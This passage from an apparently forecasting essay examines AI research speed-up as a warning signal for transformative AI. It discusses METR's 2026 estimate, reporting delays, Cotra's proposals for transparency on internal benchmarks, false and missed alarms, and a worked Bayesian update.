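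Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the expected 4 times or so. Underestimating this gap may help explain the surprise of 2026. The gap also means that AI can help a great deal with research while its abilities elsewhere remain modest.

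The surprise of 2026 is evidence about how well people predict research uplift. Nobody has yet observed a research speed-up run its course, so the surprise can't be used to judge how well uplift predicts transformative AI.

### How much warning it gives

Anthropic's models began improving faster around October 2025, and METR published its estimate about 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. METR also said that day that it was plausible the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July, nearly four months earlier.

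Delays like these matter most when the signal is strongest. Suppose AI able to transform the economy is five years away at the current pace of progress, and then that pace suddenly doubles. If the new pace holds, the AI arrives after 30 months, and a public report at month 13 gives 17 months' warning. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the AI arrives after about 17 months, and the same report gives only about four months' warning.

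*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an early list of signs to look for, called AI's effect on AI research probably the most important question, but doubted that anyone outside the leading developers could observe it. Surveys are a poor replacement because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how common overestimation is.

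In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton describe Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, so that a company couldn't hide a much better model by releasing only slightly improved products. She would also track the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, and how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions. These measures wouldn't show the pace of progress, but would be harder to inflate than the share of code that AI writes.

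Companies are reluctant to help their rivals, so Cotra considers having a third party publish a combined figure. But there are so few leading developers that people could probably guess whose data was whose. Confidential reports to a government agency would avoid this, but she doubts that a small agency could interpret changing indicators quickly or convince the public that an alarm was justified. Her concern seems reasonable given how much METR and Anthropic's researchers struggled to interpret the October data.

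### False alarms and missed alarms

Research uplift could rise for a while without leading to transformative AI. In the slow scenario of *What Indicators Should We Watch*, developers use AI wherever they can, but it only doubles the speed of the people looking for new ideas. Models still lack the breakthroughs they need, and by 2035 AI has changed some industries without transforming the economy. For a year or two, an observer at one of these developers would see much the same rise in uplift as at the start of an intelligence explosion.

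OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 is a real example of this difficulty, although agents did not cause it. Anyone who took the first few months as evidence of compounding would so far have been wrong, because the new pace then held steady. They would still have been right to expect better models sooner.

Transformative AI could also arrive without the signal. AI's help might only make up for ideas getting harder to find, as may have happened at Google, and developers would then reach transformative AI at the old pace. AI might automate much ordinary work before it speeds up research, as Erdil and Barnett expect. Or research might speed up at a company that admits no outside evaluators. Steady progress at the developers outsiders can observe is therefore only modest evidence that transformative AI is far away.

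### A worked example

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to revise an estimate. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, or odds of 0.25. The first two rows below are illustrative assumptions, and the third follows from them.

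| | If transformative AI arrives by 2031 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that AI doubles the pace at a leading developer by late 2026 | 60% | 20% |
| Assumed chance of a report like METR's: 90% if AI did double the pace, 30% if it did not | the same | the same |
| Resulting chance of such a report | 66% | 42% |

If the forecaster were certain that AI had doubled the pace, the likelihood ratio would be 60/20 = 3, which would raise the odds to 0.75 and the probability from 20% to 43%. But the forecaster has only a report of this, and the gain could have come from reasoning training or a larger model instead. That uncertainty lowers the ratio to 66/42, or about 1.6, so the probability rises only to 28%.

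If speed-ups often level off, the evidence is weaker still. Raising the 20% in the first row to 40% lowers the ratio to 1.2 and the final probability to 23%. Under the original assumptions, a forecaster who started at 5% would end at about 8%, and one who started at 50% would end at 61%. The same report would therefore move them somewhat further apart.

If the forecaster instead knew that AI had not doubled the pace of research anywhere, the ratio would be 40/80, and the probability would fall from 20% to 11%. It would stay well above zero because the assumptions allow a 40% chance of no such speed-up by late 2026 even if transformative AI arrives by 2031.

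Better evidence about the cause would make the signal much more useful. If publishing the redacted data cut the chance of a mistaken report from 30% to 10%, the same finding would raise the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 36% instead of 28%.
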